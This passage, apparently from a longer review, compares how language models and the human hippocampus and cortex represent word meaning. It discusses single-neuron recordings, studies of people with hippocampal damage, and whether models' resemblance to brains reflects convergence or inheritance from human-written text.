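Most of these comparisons involve the cortex, but Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, so a word's meaning was spread across many neurons, as it is across the numbers in an embedding. When the researchers measured meaning with models such as BERT, whose vectors depend on context, words that differed more in meaning produced patterns of activity that differed more.

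With Word2Vec's fixed vectors, the relation was reversed. This counts against the simplest form of the convergence argument. If co-occurrence alone determined the shared representation, Word2Vec's vectors should have matched the neurons at least roughly.

The relation was also reversed for words with very similar meanings, even with BERT. Franch and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus pushes similar words apart so they are easier to tell apart in noise. Hippocampal patterns for overlapping routes separate in a similar way, and memory keys work better when they are distinct. The hippocampal geometry is therefore not simply a copy of the model's.

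Members of the same group have since studied bilingual people. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, hippocampal activity preserved the relations between concepts across two languages, although each language had its own directions for reading them out. PsyPost's *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* describes notable similarities between this geometry and the embeddings of a multilingual language model. Benjamin Hayden, a senior author of the study, cautioned that these similarities don't mean AI works exactly like the brain.

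These correlations don't show that understanding speech requires this hippocampal code. Katlowitz (2025) reports that hippocampal neurons continue to process meaning and make predictions in patients under general anaesthesia, so a neural code for meaning can evidently be active without conscious understanding.

### Language without a hippocampus

Hippocampal damage is the closest equivalent in people to ablating part of a network. Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost much of both hippocampi in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation. In 1997 Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in childhood. They had great difficulty remembering daily life, yet their speech and literacy were in the low average to average range.

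*A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* suggests that people may need the hippocampus only while they are learning new meanings, and not once a language is familiar. Even this limited role is doubtful as a general rule, because the three young people acquired much of their language after the damage, though some hippocampal tissue may have survived.

*Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language* argues the opposite. It cites evidence that listening to natural speech engages memory for events and changes, for at least 12 hours, how people represent meanings. There is also evidence that a pronoun reactivates hippocampal cells that respond selectively to the noun the pronoun refers to. The hippocampus could therefore help listeners keep track of who "she" is in a long story without being necessary for ordinary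 sentences.

If so, the cortex is the better comparison for most of what a language model does. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that responded to particular word meanings, with activity that varied depending on the sentence. The hippocampus is still a reasonable comparison for attention when a model retrieves something from much earlier in a text.

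### Information, geometry and algorithm

The claim that brains and language models have the same representations can mean that they contain the same information, arrange it in the same geometry, or compute with it by the same algorithm, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Brain scores are evidence about what information language models and brains share, and they show an incomplete match. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that the brain responses GPT-2 XL failed to predict mostly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Training the model further on these subjects improved the match, so it could learn some of the missing information from text. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning in the human brain* reports another gap, which its title describes.

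Franch and colleagues compared distances, which tests the geometry more directly. But different algorithms can use the same geometry. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents the months in a circle but does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition.

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain corresponds to layered hierarchy of large language models* looks for a shared algorithm by comparing the order of a model's layers with the timing of activity in the brain's language areas, and reports that the two correspond. This rules out some possibilities, but any system that builds complex features from simpler ones should produce a similar order. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* tests a more specific idea, that hippocampal neurons represent a word in context by a weighted sum of their usual responses to it and to the surrounding words. To show that this works like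 attention, researchers would also have to show that the weights come from matching queries with keys.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation in language. In vision, they already knew the order of the brain's main processing stages and could check whether a network's layers matched it. They don't know the stages of language processing well enough to do the same.

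### Do language models inherit their maps?

People who write about places have cognitive maps, and many have also looked at printed maps. A language model trained on their writing could resemble the human brain because it learned from what human brains produced. In that case, the resemblance would not be evidence that brains and language models converged independently.

Pezzulo and colleagues argue that human language rests on models of the world that people gain by acting in it, whereas current AI often builds other knowledge on language. *Representing Beauty* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because what people project into their work may help networks reach universal representations faster. Even if that is right, the resemblance between networks and brains can't count as independent confirmation, because the networks learn from what people have made.

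Images don't remove the problem, because people choose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people, which could make the surviving designs more human-like than learning about the world requires.

The best evidence that brains and language models arrive at the same representations independently would come from models trained on data that people's maps didn't shape. Park's networks meet this condition because a program computed their answers from coordinates, but nobody has compared them with brains. The TEM-transformer learned from simulated movement, but its designers built in a separate position code.

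Matches in something that text doesn't convey would also help. A model can learn from a sentence that Lisbon is west of Madrid, but not how neurons encode that fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count is a useful case because software often sets the line breaks, and writers don't need a mental map of how many characters they have typed. If the model's locally tuned features resemble place cells, the resemblance probably didn't come from the writers' mental maps.

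A direct test could use an invented town. Researchers could train one group of models on descriptions by people who had explored the town in virtual reality, and another on automatically generated records of random walks through it. They could compare both groups' representations with hippocampal recordings from the explorers. If only the models trained on human descriptions matched the recordings, and they also reproduced the explorers' mistakes about distance and direction, the more likely explanation would be that models inherit their maps from human descriptions.
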